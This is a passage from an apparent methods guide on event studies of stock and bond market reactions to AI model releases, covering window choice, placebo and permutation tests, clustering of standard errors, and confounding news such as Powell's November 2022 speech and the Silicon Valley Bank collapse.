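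ChatGPT is the standard event partly because it became a success. A researcher working on 1 December 2022 would have had little reason to choose it over two earlier OpenAI releases, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the programming model Codex. Researchers who study only the releases that turned out to matter will overestimate how strongly investors react to a typical release.

Pooling many releases reduces both problems. If other news is unrelated to the release dates, averaging over 30 separate windows of 31 days would cut the standard deviation in the example from 33 basis points to about six. In practice the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi's 30 release dates fall within 38 months, or about 800 trading days, while 30 windows of 61 days add up to 1,830. The average trading day therefore belongs to more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi follow Björkegren in using a regression that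 divides each day's change among the releases whose windows include it. This fully corrects for the overlap only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up, which they acknowledge is doubtful.

Pooling also mixes good and bad surprises. By 2025, the year of 16 of the 30 dates, investors knew that new models would keep coming, so the news was whether each one was better or worse than they had expected. Andrews and Farboodi sort the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved later. If each encouraging release lowered yields by ten basis points and each disappointing one raised them by ten, the average over all 30 would be a fall of only 1.3 basis points. A weakness of this sorting is that forecasters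 may have been responding to something other than the release.

The choice of which releases to pool can matter as much as the choice of window. Björkegren extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's list to 47 releases, of which 23 were open-weight models that anyone can download. Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When he pooled the two groups, the effect was close to zero. A researcher could therefore find a fall, a rise or almost no effect, depending on which releases she counted as major.

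### Fixing the choices before looking at returns

A researcher can guard against most of these problems by writing down her choices, in this order, before she examines any returns.

1. *The news and its audience.* She states what investors are supposed to have learned and which investors had to learn it. A new result that only specialists can interpret may take longer to affect prices than an app that anyone can try.
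2. *The date.* She adopts a rule that does not use prices, such as the first public announcement, and decides how to treat holidays and announcements made after the market closes. If she expects a delay, she adds a second date based on searches or app rankings and reports both results.
3. *The list of events.* She sets the criteria for a major release and includes every release that meets them, however little attention it received.
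4. *The window.* She picks one main window based on known early access and on how quickly attention spread after earlier releases. She also names one shorter and one longer window and commits to reporting all three.
5. *The exposure measure.* She uses data from before the event. Ceccarelli and Wang take ESG scores available by 31 October 2022, and one of their three measures of AI exposure is the growth in a firm's share of AI-skilled workers between 2010 and 2021. Another comes from Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had a later OpenAI model judge which of 19,265 job tasks such tools could speed up. Nobody could have made that measure before ChatGPT existed, but the model judged descriptions of tasks and did not see share prices.

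These precautions can't fully protect a study of ChatGPT's release, because anyone designing one now already knows which shares rose in December 2022. A researcher can still file a dated plan for the next major release and apply it unchanged.

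## Estimating the reaction and its uncertainty

After choosing the event, the window and the exposure measure, the researcher calculates the reaction. The procedure is based on the 1969 study of stock splits by Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll, and MacKinlay describes the standard version in his 1997 survey. Ceccarelli and Wang apply it to ChatGPT in three steps.

1. *Beta.* They estimate each share's beta from the 250 trading days between day −280 and day −31, counting from the release. The gap before the release keeps early leaks out of the estimate. They drop any share with fewer than 70 days of data.
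2. *CAR.* For each of the twelve days in the window, they take the share's return above the risk-free interest rate and subtract beta times the market's return above that rate, then add up the results. They do not subtract α, the share's usual drift. A share that had been losing 0.05% a day against this benchmark, and kept doing so, would therefore show a CAR of −0.6% over twelve days without any news.
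3. *Regression.* They fit an equation that relates each firm's CAR to its ESG score, which they took from before the event:

CAR = b × ESG score + effects of other characteristics + industry average + error

The other characteristics include size, debt, profitability, beta and AI exposure. The slope b is the estimated difference in reaction between two firms in the same industry that are alike in these respects but one ESG point apart. For this window it is 0.80 percentage points, as given earlier, with a standard error of 0.29. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. This estimate is nearly three standard errors from zero, so its p-value is well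 below 5%, provided the standard error is right.

The estimate also depends on the benchmark. When Ceccarelli and Wang add benchmarks for company size, valuation and recent performance to the market's return, b falls to 0.68. When they instead subtract the market's return from each share's return, which assumes every beta is one, b falls to 0.50.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that a wrong benchmark biases the estimated effect, especially in volatile markets and over long windows. They propose synthetic control, which replaces the market index with a mix of other shares that closely tracked the firm before the event. *Does the market model provide a good counterfactual for event studies* disputes the practical benefit, reporting no improvement over the traditional market model in simulations or merger data. Synthetic control also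 requires shares that the event did not affect, which are hard to find after the release of a general-purpose technology.

### One date, many firms

The 1,830 firms in Ceccarelli and Wang's main sample have an average CAR of −0.62%, with a standard deviation of 10%. If the firms' CARs were independent, the standard error of that average would be 10 ÷ √1,830, or about 0.23 percentage points. The average would then be 2.7 standard errors below zero, and a researcher might conclude that ChatGPT had hurt the typical firm.

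But share prices move together even after she has removed the market's movement. Small firms tend to rise and fall at the same time, as do oil producers and heavily indebted firms. If N firms have CARs with standard deviation σ and an average pairwise correlation of ρ (rho), then

standard error of the average = σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N]

With a correlation of only 0.02, the standard error is about 1.4 points, six times as large as with no correlation. The 1,830 firms then give an average only as precise as 49 independent firms would, and −0.62% could easily be due to chance. Adding firms would barely help, because the standard error cannot fall below 1.4 points with this correlation.

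Comparing firms with high and low ESG scores removes any common movement, but not news that affects the two groups differently. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, split the slope from a regression like Ceccarelli and Wang's into three parts:

estimated slope = effect of the event + effect of other news + sampling error

A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the error caused by other news. The usual standard error measures only the sampling error, so in a large sample it can be tiny even when the estimate is far from the effect of the event.

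Cohn and colleagues illustrate this with three dates in 2019. Firms that invested heavily had higher returns than other firms when the United States and China reached a tentative trade agreement, and again when British MPs voted against leaving the European Union without a deal. They had lower returns after a "Blood Moon" lunar eclipse, which many cultures regard as a bad omen. All three relationships were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the relationship between investment and returns was significant at that level on 49% of all trading days that year.

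They then repeated the exercise for eight firm characteristics, including size, debt and cash holdings, on all 7,811 trading days from 1991 to 2021. If the standard errors were adequate for judging an event, about 5% of ordinary days would show a significant slope.

| How the researcher calculates the slope and its standard error | One-day returns | Five-day returns |
|---|---|---|
| Treats firms as independent | 42% | 49% |
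| Clusters by industry | 29% | 34% |
| Clusters by industry and compares firms within industries | 24% | 29% |
| Does both, subtracts the market benchmark and controls for the other characteristics | 20% | 26% |

The last row is closest to Ceccarelli and Wang's main regression, which uses a twelve-day window. The problem gets worse as the window lengthens. The slopes on these ordinary days are mostly real, in the sense that firms with more cash, for example, did do better that day. A researcher would be wrong to attribute that difference to the event under study.

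Clustering standard errors by industry allows for any correlation between the returns of firms in the same industry, but assumes none between firms in different industries. It therefore accounts for a change in the oil price that hits all oil producers, but not for a rise in interest rates that hits indebted firms in every industry, or a sudden dislike of small companies. Cohn and colleagues find that 49 industry categories explain only about as much of the daily differences between shares' returns as the single most important pattern in those returns, which explained between 4% and 8% in the four years they examined closely. They would have had to multiply the average industry-clustered standard error by 2.2 to bring the rate of false positives down to 5%.

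### Comparing the event with ordinary dates

A better test uses ordinary days to find out how large the effect of other news usually is. For a single share, this means comparing its abnormal return on the event date with its own abnormal returns on earlier dates, as *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* recommends. Cohn and colleagues do the same with regression slopes, developing an idea that Sefcik and Thompson published in 1986:

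1. Run the regression for the event date, and run it again for each of 199 earlier dates.
2. Subtract the average of the 199 earlier slopes from the event-date slope. This gives the estimated effect of the event.
3. Count how many earlier slopes lie further from that average than the event-date slope does, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

If two of the 199 ordinary slopes are more extreme, the p-value is 0.01. Counting the more extreme slopes works better than dividing by a standard deviation because extreme slopes are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. None of the three relationships from 2019 is significant at the 10% level under this test.

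Of the papers with this design that Cohn and colleagues found in three leading finance journals over ten years, only 13% used such a comparison. Ceccarelli and Wang include it as a robustness check, and their ESG result passes with a p-value of 0.01.

The test assumes that other news during the event window comes from the same distribution as news on the earlier dates. If the earlier period was unusually calm, ordinary turbulence in the event window will look like a reaction, and if it was unusually turbulent, a real reaction may not stand out. The test also cannot identify whether an extreme slope was caused by the AI release or by another rare event in the same window.

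Long windows are also a problem because a price history contains fewer separate ones. Fitting in 199 separate twelve-day windows would take about nine and a half years of prices. Ceccarelli and Wang downloaded prices going back only to November 2021, which leaves room for about 22 before the release. Any larger number must overlap, so two "more extreme" windows could be the same episode measured a day apart. With 22 separate windows, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.04 if the researcher counts the event window itself, as she should with so few. Their p-value of 0.01 therefore suggests more precision than a year of data can supply.

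### Separating overlapping releases

The regression that Andrews and Farboodi use for overlapping windows works as follows.

First, they calculate the change in a bond's yield on every trading day. They then label each day by its distance from every release within 30 trading days. For example, 6 August 2025 was 20 trading days after xAI released Grok 4, one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5. The regression treats that day's change in yield as the sum of three typical effects and an error:

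change on 6 August = α(+20) + α(+1) + α(−1) + other news

Here α(+1) is the typical change in yield one day after a release. Every day in the sample gives an equation like this, and the computer finds the 61 values, from α(−30) to α(+30), that best fit all the equations. Their sum is the total change in yield over the window around a typical release.

If GPT-5 had a much larger effect than Claude Opus 4.1, the assumption that effects are equal and add up could lead the regression to attribute part of GPT-5's effect to the wrong release and the wrong day.

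Yields may also have drifted up or down throughout the period, in which case they would drift around any set of dates. Björkegren allows for this by adding the average daily change to the equation. Andrews and Farboodi leave it out and compare their estimate with estimates for placebo dates, which include the same drift.

### Two ways of making placebo dates

The standard errors for such a regression are not fully reliable with a few dozen events. Björkegren tested his method on placebo dates and found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only about 91% or 92% of the time. Both Björkegren and the team of Andrews and Farboodi therefore also use permutation tests, which do not depend on a formula for the standard error.

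For their permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi pick 30 trading days at random, keeping the true number of releases in each calendar year: one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. They run the whole regression on these placebo dates and record the total change in yield. They repeat this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produce a fall as large as the real one. If 100 of the 5,000 placebo estimates are lower than the real estimate, the chance of such a fall on random dates is about 2%. They double this to 4% because they would also have taken notice of an equally unusual rise.

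The permutation test assumes that, within a year, AI companies are as likely to release a model on one trading day as on any other. That is questionable, because companies may rush out a model when a rival releases one, and three of the dates fall between 12 and 18 November 2025. If real releases cluster more than random dates do, one piece of unrelated news can affect several windows, and the test may understate the uncertainty. A low p-value is evidence against the joint hypothesis that releases have no effect on yields and that their timing is random.

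The time-shift test, which Andrews and Farboodi believe is new to economics, keeps the real pattern of releases, including any bunching. They shift the whole history of yields against the release dates, one trading day at a time, up to 199 days in each direction, and rerun the regression after each shift. If releases have no effect on yields, the estimate from the true alignment should not stand out from the 398 shifted estimates.

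Neighbouring shifts give almost the same estimate, so the 398 estimates are far from independent. To compensate, Andrews and Farboodi count the more extreme estimates, add one, and divide by 200 instead of 399. If five shifted estimates are lower than the real one, the chance of such a fall is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%, and doubling this gives a p-value of 6%.

The time-shift test assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period, so that a stretch from early 2023 is a fair substitute for one from late 2024. A lasting change in how much yields move from day to day would violate this assumption. The test requires no assumption about how companies choose their release dates, but it does require 199 trading days of data after the last release, which forced Andrews and Farboodi to drop eight of their 30 dates.

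Researchers can also shuffle labels or rankings instead of dates. To test whether open-weight and closed models affect yields differently, Björkegren keeps the real release dates and randomly reassigns them to the two groups. He needs to assume only that the labels would be interchangeable if openness made no difference. Andrews and Farboodi rank their releases by the change in forecasts of when general AI will arrive and again by the change in yields, then shuffle one ranking to see how often chance produces as close a match. They must assume that the releases are interchangeable, which is doubtful because their windows overlap and neighbouring releases therefore share much of the same change in yields.

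### Testing many bonds at once

Andrews and Farboodi's main results cover ordinary Treasury bonds of seven maturities and inflation-linked ones of five, or twelve series in all. If AI releases had no effect, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest correction, multiplying every p-value by twelve, is too severe here because the series are not independent. Ten-year and fifteen-year yields, for example, move almost together, so testing both is not much different from testing one.

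Andrews and Farboodi instead build the correction into the placebo exercise. For each set of placebo dates, they record only the largest rise and the largest fall among the twelve series. They compare the largest real fall with the distribution of largest placebo falls, and do the same for rises. Because the twelve series keep their natural correlation in every placebo run, the correction is no stricter than necessary. It needs no assumptions beyond those of the underlying permutation or time-shift test. However, the most volatile series will usually supply the largest placebo change, so the test may miss a change in a steadier series that is small but unusual for that series.

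This gives one p-value for each combination of test and window. A reader can combine the 15-day and 30-day windows into a single figure by doubling the smaller p-value. For the permutation test on all 30 releases, this turns 0.039 into 0.078. The correction covers only the tests that a researcher reports.

### Weak tests and selective results

Tests that guard properly against false alarms often miss real effects. Cohn and colleagues measured this by adding an artificial effect to real share returns. When a difference of one standard deviation in a firm characteristic raised five-day returns by half a percentage point, their basic test detected the effect at the 5% level only 32% of the time. A refined version detected it 61% of the time. This version gives less weight to pairs of firms whose returns usually move together, because such pairs provide less independent information.

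Ceccarelli and Wang's estimate amounts to about 0.76 percentage points per standard deviation of ESG score, over twelve days instead of five. Allowing for the extra noise in the longer window, an effect of this size is about as hard to detect as the artificial effect Cohn and colleagues used. If ESG scores behave like the average characteristic Cohn and colleagues studied, the basic test would miss a true effect this large about two times in three.

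When a study has low power, failing to find a reaction is weak evidence that investors did not react. Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 points and the standard error is 0.4. An estimate must exceed about 0.78 to be significant, which will happen roughly a quarter of the time. Every significant positive estimate will then overstate the effect by more than half.

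With few events, it also helps to check whether one or two of them produce the result. Andrews and Farboodi drop every possible set of one, two or three release dates, more than 4,500 combinations. Yields still fall around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward, although the fall is no longer significant when some sets of two or three dates are dropped.

Changes of specification are harder to survey because no complete list of them exists. The earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, as Björkegren describes it, mainly used releases from 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek and measured the median change in yields. The 2026 version extends to December 2025, leaves DeepSeek out of the main sample and uses the regression. There are good reasons for each change, and yields fall in both versions. Andrews and Farboodi also report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek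 to their list. The exception is Björkegren's longer list, which includes many open-weight models and gives an average effect close to zero.

Choices that readers never see are the hardest to correct for. A researcher who tries three event windows, three benchmarks and three ESG rating agencies has 27 estimates to choose from, and even an honest researcher may choose the most striking one because it looks the most sensible. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find a reaction than studies that find none.

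ChatGPT's release is especially vulnerable to this because so many people have studied the same few weeks. Suppose 40 teams each test a different firm characteristic, all of them unrelated to investors' reaction to ChatGPT. With the 26% false-alarm rate in the last row of the table, about ten teams would find a significant result. Even with a well-calibrated test, about two would. A single piece of unrelated news in December 2022 could have produced several of these findings, so they would not confirm one another, and independent confirmation has to come from a different date.

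## Ruling out other news

A statistical test can show that prices moved unusually around an AI release, but not that the release moved them. To show that the release was the cause, a researcher needs to list what else investors learned in the same days and check whether that news could have produced the same pattern.

### The two weeks around ChatGPT's release

The table covers the twelve trading days of CAR[-1,+10], with the daily change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

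| Date (2022) | Event day | S&P 500 | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | −1 | −0.2% | China promises faster vaccination of the elderly |
| 30 November | 0 | +3.1% | Federal Reserve chair speaks on interest rates |
| 1 December | +1 | −0.1% | US inflation slows on the Fed's preferred measure |
| 2 December | +2 | −0.1% | US jobs report beats forecasts |
| 5 December | +3 | −1.8% | Survey of US service firms beats forecasts |
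| 6 December | +4 | −1.4% | Heads of large US banks warn of a recession |
| 7 December | +5 | −0.2% | China drops many of its Covid restrictions |
| 8 December | +6 | +0.8% | |
| 9 December | +7 | −0.7% | US wholesale prices rise more than forecast |
| 12 December | +8 | +1.4% | Police arrest the founder of FTX after the market closes |
| 13 December | +9 | +0.7% | US consumer price inflation comes in below forecasts |
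| 14 December | +10 | −0.6% | Fed raises rates and projects further rises |

The largest move came on the day of the release, and it has an obvious explanation other than ChatGPT. In *Inflation and the Labor Market*, a speech that afternoon, US Federal Reserve chair Powell (2022) said that the Fed might slow its interest rate rises as soon as December. Axios' *Fed chair Powell* (2022) reported that he considered the timing "far less significant" than how high rates would have to go and how long they would stay there, but investors evidently reacted more to the possible slowdown.

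Most of the other scheduled news also bore on interest rates. On 2 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 263,000 jobs in November, against forecasts of about 200,000, which gave the Fed a reason to keep raising rates. Annual inflation, reported on 13 December, was 7.1%, a little below forecasts, and gave the Fed a reason to stop. Investors expected the half-point rise the next day. According to the investment firm Greenleaf Trust (2022), the surprise was in the Fed's projections. In *Chair Powell's Press Conference*, Powell (2022) told reporters that the median projection for the Fed's interest rate at the end of 2023 was now 5.1%, half a point higher than in September. A researcher who listed only the rate rise would therefore miss the news that surprised investors.

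Two other stories continued throughout the window. China was abandoning its zero-Covid policy, which improved the prospects of airlines, casinos and commodity producers. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and investors were still finding out which firms had lost money with it. FTX's collapse is a particular concern for Saggu and Ante's study of AI-themed cryptocurrencies, because it had shaken that entire market less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

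### How other news can look like an AI effect

The market model removes the effect of a market rise like that of 30 November only if the estimate of beta is right. Suppose a share's true beta is 1.3 and the researcher has estimated 1.0. When the market rises 3.1%, the share should rise about 4.0% with no news of its own. The researcher expects 3.1% and records an abnormal return of 0.9 percentage points, which she may attribute to ChatGPT. Errors of this size are common for individual shares, because a year of returns gives only a rough estimate and betas change as firms borrow or enter new businesses.

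Such errors average out across firms unless they are related to the characteristic under study. If low-scoring firms had betas that were too high, their reaction to ChatGPT would look worse than it was.

This can't explain much of Ceccarelli and Wang's main result, however. The market's daily moves over the twelve days add up to a rise of only 0.9%, because the market lost most of its early gain the following week. To produce their difference of 0.80 points per ESG point, the betas of firms one ESG point apart would have to be wrong by about 0.9 relative to each other, which is more than twice the standard deviation of beta in their whole sample (0.36). Their result for the three-day window is much more vulnerable. The market rose 2.8% from 29 November to 1 December, so a relative error of 0.08 would be enough to produce the 0.23-point difference they find.

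News about interest rates can also move the share prices of firms with the same beta by different amounts. Suppose investors require a 9% return from two firms, and expect one firm's profits to grow by 6% a year and the other's by 2%. Each firm is worth its profit divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If the required return falls to 8.9%, the fast-growing firm's value rises by 3.4% and the slow-growing firm's by 1.4%. Firms with high AI exposure may well have better growth prospects than others, and large firms often get higher ESG scores than small ones. A change in the outlook for rates can then be mistaken for a reaction to AI, or for a reward for good management.

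Something of this kind seems to have happened in December 2022. In Ceccarelli and Wang's regression, firms with high market values relative to their assets did worse, by about 0.7 points per standard deviation, and indebted firms did better by about the same amount. Neither difference is obviously connected to a chatbot, yet both are almost as large as the one for ESG scores and look statistically significant with the usual standard errors.

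When they compare the event with ordinary dates, neither of these differences stands out (p-values of about 0.8 and 0.2), but the ESG difference still does. This supports their case, though, as already noted, a year of prices contains few separate windows.

### What each defence can and can't do

Shortening the window, the usual advice, makes the problem worse for ChatGPT if the window still contains 30 November, because the speech that day then accounts for nearly all of the market's movement. All five windows that Ceccarelli and Wang report start on 29 November and include the speech. A better window would start the day after the release and end before the inflation figures. CAR[+1,+8], from 1 to 12 December, excludes the speech, the inflation release and the Fed's decision. It loses little of the reaction to ChatGPT by starting a day late, since few investors could have tried the chatbot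 before the market closed on 30 November. However, it still contains the jobs report and China's announcement of 7 December, and it would miss any reaction in the two trading days cut from the end.

A factor model subtracts the returns of several groups of shares as well as the market's. If small firms as a group fell that week, a small firm's expected return falls too. This adjustment lowered Ceccarelli and Wang's estimate from 0.80 to 0.68, so the groups they added explain some of the difference but not most of it. However, the model removes only the patterns researchers include, and their version has no factor for debt or for sensitivity to interest rates. It also assumes that each firm responds to the factors as it did during the estimation period. Their period ran from November 2021 to October 2022, when the Fed was raising rates faster and faster. Firms may respond differently to the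 prospect of slower increases.

Comparing firms within an industry removes much of the effect of the news from China. If all airline stocks rise, the industry average rises too, and the researcher sees only whether some airlines rose more than others. But a casino company with most of its business in Macau gained far more from China's reopening than one that operates only in Nevada. FTX's collapse also affected banks unequally. Silvergate, which served cryptocurrency firms, was losing deposits, while most banks had nothing to do with FTX. If rating agencies had given the exposed banks low scores for how they manage AI, those banks' losses would look like a penalty for managing it badly.

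Ceccarelli and Wang rely most on an interaction with AI exposure, which tests whether the gap between well-managed and badly managed firms is wider among heavy users of AI than among light users. A general sell-off of badly managed firms should widen the gap in both groups, so subtracting one gap from the other removes its effect. This is a stronger defence than controlling for AI exposure separately, because a rival explanation must also explain why the news hurt badly managed firms more when they used AI heavily.

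News unrelated to AI, such as a change in interest rates, could also widen the gap between firms with high and low ESG scores among heavy users of AI. This could happen if heavy users are mostly fast-growing firms, and fast-growing firms with low scores depend more on cheap borrowing than those with high scores. A researcher can check by adding interactions between ESG score and size, valuation, debt and beta, and seeing whether the interaction between ESG score and AI exposure remains. Ceccarelli and Wang control for these characteristics but do not report such interactions. Heavy users are also only about 17% of the firms with data, so one or two unusual industries could have a large influence on the result.

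Hourly prices help most with scheduled news. The Fed released the text of Powell's speech at 1:30 p.m., and the Federal Reserve (2022) published its December decision at 2 p.m. The jobs and inflation figures come out at 8:30 a.m., before the stock market opens. A researcher could drop the few hours after each announcement and would lose little of the reaction to ChatGPT, which built up over days. But she couldn't use hourly prices to isolate that reaction, because investors didn't learn what the chatbot could do in any single hour. Dropping hours also doesn't remove the effects of unscheduled news, and it may not remove all the effects of scheduled news, since investors may need longer than an afternoon to work out what a change in rates means for a small company.

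Another possible comparison is with firms in countries where people could not use the product. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but China was lifting its Covid restrictions during these two weeks, so using Chinese firms as a control group would introduce more unrelated news than it removed. The comparison would be imperfect even in a month with less news, because foreign investors who had tried the chatbot could trade many Chinese shares, and a Chinese exporter could lose business to an American rival that used it. Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in April 2023 allows a similar comparison at a time with different news, although investors could reasonably expect the block to end.

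Placebo dates show how far ordinary news moves the estimate, but some windows contain more news than others. The ChatGPT window had a jobs report, an inflation release and a Fed decision, while many twelve-day windows have only one or two of these. A fairer comparison would use earlier windows that also ended on the day of a Fed decision. In 2022 there were only seven before the December meeting, and the Fed raised rates by 0.75 points at each of the last four. Seven windows are too few for a precise p-value, but if the ESG difference was just as large in two or three of them, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for it.

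### Silicon Valley Bank and GPT-4

Other news is harder to rule out in bond studies, because they can't compare firms. For example, Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology start-ups, collapsed on Friday 10 March 2023. The following Tuesday, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. The February inflation figures also came out that morning.

Frightened investors bought government bonds, and many concluded that the Fed would have to stop raising rates. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by more than 40 basis points, from about 4% on 8 March to about 3.55% on 13 March, before either model was out. Andrews and Farboodi associate AI releases with a change in the same direction. A study of share prices would face a similar problem. On 13 March First Republic, another regional bank, lost more than 60% of its market value. Banks employ many people whose tasks a language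 model could speed up, so a researcher comparing firms by AI exposure might have concluded that GPT-4 had frightened investors in the most exposed firms.

Pooling many releases reduces the effect of such an episode but does not remove it. The fall of 8 to 13 March lies inside the 30-day windows around both GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot, which was announced on 6 February and whose window runs to 21 March. In a simple average over 30 releases, this fall would contribute about three basis points to a total fall that exceeds ten basis points at some maturities.

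Andrews and Farboodi name the bank's collapse as one reason for their leave-out tests. Dropping only the GPT-4 date leaves the collapse in the 30-day results, because Bard's window also includes it. They also dropped both dates together, which removes the collapse, and this did not reverse the fall they had found.

The end of 2023 may be a bigger problem than the bank. The ten-year yield fell from about 4.9% at the end of October to about 3.9% at the end of December, as inflation slowed and the Fed began to signal rate cuts. Three of the 30 releases came in those two months: xAI's Grok 1, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini 1.0. A researcher should look first at the result without these three, because their timing is a specific reason to distrust them. The number of combinations that pass is less informative, since most of the thousands tested leave at least two of the three in the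 sample.

### Controlling for news directly

Instead of dropping dates, Andrews and Farboodi can also try to measure the other news and subtract its effect. They add three daily series to their regression:

- Citigroup's Economic Surprise Index, which tracks how far economic data differ from forecasts
- the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect the stock market to swing, calculated from option prices
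- the San Francisco Fed's index of the economic sentiment of news articles

The controls include each day's value and the values for the previous fifteen days, in case bond prices respond slowly. With these controls, yields still fall around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward, and the fall remains significant for longer-term bonds.

This makes it less likely that a run of weak economic data explains the result, but the controls are rough. The surprise index covers only data releases, so it would miss a speech like Powell's. The VIX should pick up a banking panic, but the regression estimates a single typical relationship between the VIX and yields. A bank failure lowers yields while an inflation scare raises them, so the control will remove too much of one effect and too little of the other.

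Controls can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If an AI release makes investors more nervous, it may raise the VIX, and controlling for the VIX then removes that part of the effect.

AI companies might also time their releases around events that move bond prices. The basic permutation test treats release dates as random, so it would fail if, for example, companies tended to launch products just after Fed meetings. Andrews and Farboodi therefore draw placebo dates from six other calendars: Fed meetings, inflation releases, jobs reports, retail sales reports, auctions of long-term government bonds, and the annual conferences of large technology firms. If one of these calendars explained the fall in yields around AI releases, dates drawn from it should show a similar fall. For long-term bonds, the fall around the releases that brought forecasts forward is still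 significant against all six.

This check is limited because some calendars are short. The list of conferences has 18 dates, fewer than the 30 releases they replace, so the check can randomise only which dates count as good news about AI and which as bad. None of the six calendars contains all the real release dates either. The check is good evidence against a simple habit, such as launching after Fed meetings, but weaker evidence against a mixture of habits or against bad luck, such as three releases happening to fall in the last two months of 2023.

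Andrews and Farboodi also estimate the effect separately for the period up to the end of 2023, for 2024 and for 2025, and find a fall around encouraging releases in all three. The separate estimates are imprecise because the periods have only five, three and nine such releases. But a single episode, such as the bank's collapse, cannot account for a fall in all three periods.

### When the other news is also about AI

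All these defences work best when the other news has nothing to do with AI. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology firms, fell 5.5%, an index of chipmakers fell 12% and Nvidia fell 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). That same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and fixes security flaws. A study that used the release as its event would find large negative abnormal returns at firms involved in AI. Comparing firms by AI exposure would not isolate the effect of the release, because the week's other news affected the same firms.

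That news was the US midterm election of 3 November, in which the Democrats won Congress and many governorships. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, counts 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, most of which passed. Investors feared delays to new facilities. The bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028 could be at risk.

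Three facts suggest that the election, rather than the model, caused the losses. The losses began on 4 November, the day before the launch, when the power company Vistra fell 14% and the data-centre supplier Vertiv fell 13%, as Gioino reports. The launch was also minor news, because *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) had described the plan in September, and at first only a small number of approved customers could use the model. Finally, the losses were largest among chipmakers and firms that build or run data centres, while Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2%. We would expect that pattern if investors feared construction delays, but not if they feared AI-assisted hacking.

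Even so, the election does not clearly explain the fall, because the S&P 500 had risen 1.6% on 4 November, when investors already knew the results. Some chip companies had just reported weak earnings, oil prices were rebounding, and The Straits Times describes worries about the financing of AI companies that went back to the summer. A researcher can reject GPT-6 Cyber as the main cause without knowing how much each of the other factors may have contributed.

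The safest course is to leave out any release date that coincides with other major news, but the researcher has to choose those exclusions by the calendar. If she excludes dates because the price change looks implausible, she will keep the coincidences that agree with her hypothesis. A rule such as "no release within three trading days of a national election or a bank failure" would exclude both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-4, whatever prices did afterwards.

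## Separating feared losses from expected gains

A share price combines the gains investors expect from an AI release with the losses they fear, so it can't show how worried they are. A researcher needs a rough estimate of the expected gains, and then a measure that responds mainly to the danger.

### How much investors expected to gain

Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate each firm's gains from AI based on the work its employees do. They had an OpenAI model rate the tasks in 923 US occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average for its workforce, which the researchers reconstructed from LinkedIn and other online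 profiles. Among the 100 largest US firms, IBM had the highest exposure (0.49) and Starbucks the lowest (0.12).

They then sorted shares into five portfolios by exposure, giving larger firms more weight. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the most exposed portfolio beat the least exposed one by 0.44% a day after adjustment for the market, or almost 5% over the eleven trading days. Adjusting for size, valuation, profitability and investment as well reduces the gap to 0.35% a day. The gap did not close in the following three months.

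Only about half of this gap came from gains at the most exposed firms, which beat the market benchmark by 0.21% a day. The rest came from the least exposed firms, which trailed it by 0.23%. ChatGPT gave investors no obvious reason to sell shares in restaurants and railways. But abnormal returns are measured relative to the market, so if ChatGPT raised the value of large, exposed firms, it also raised the index and made other firms appear to have lost value. We therefore can't tell from the gap whether investors marked some firms up or others down.

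News about a few large companies may also have widened the gap. Tesla was the most valuable of the 15 least exposed large firms, and its shares fell about 13% during the window, while Elon Musk was selling stock and investors worried about the time he was spending on Twitter. If Tesla made up a tenth of the least exposed portfolio, its fall would account for about half of that portfolio's shortfall.

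A regression across individual firms gives a similar result. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had a CAR 1.7 percentage points higher, or 1.4 points after the researchers controlled for whether a firm's own products benefit from AI. But the researchers calculated standard errors as if firms were independent, the assumption that produced the most false alarms when Cohn and colleagues tested ordinary days.

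The gain also depended on whether a firm had data that AI could use. Eisfeldt and colleagues had the OpenAI model read each firm's annual report and rate the evidence of useful data from 0 to 3. Among firms rated 0, higher exposure brought no measurable gain. Ten percentage points more exposure went with a CAR about 1.8 points higher among firms rated 1 and about 4 points higher among firms rated 2. A firm with a lot of data also has more to lose from a data breach, so these figures are net of any losses investors feared.

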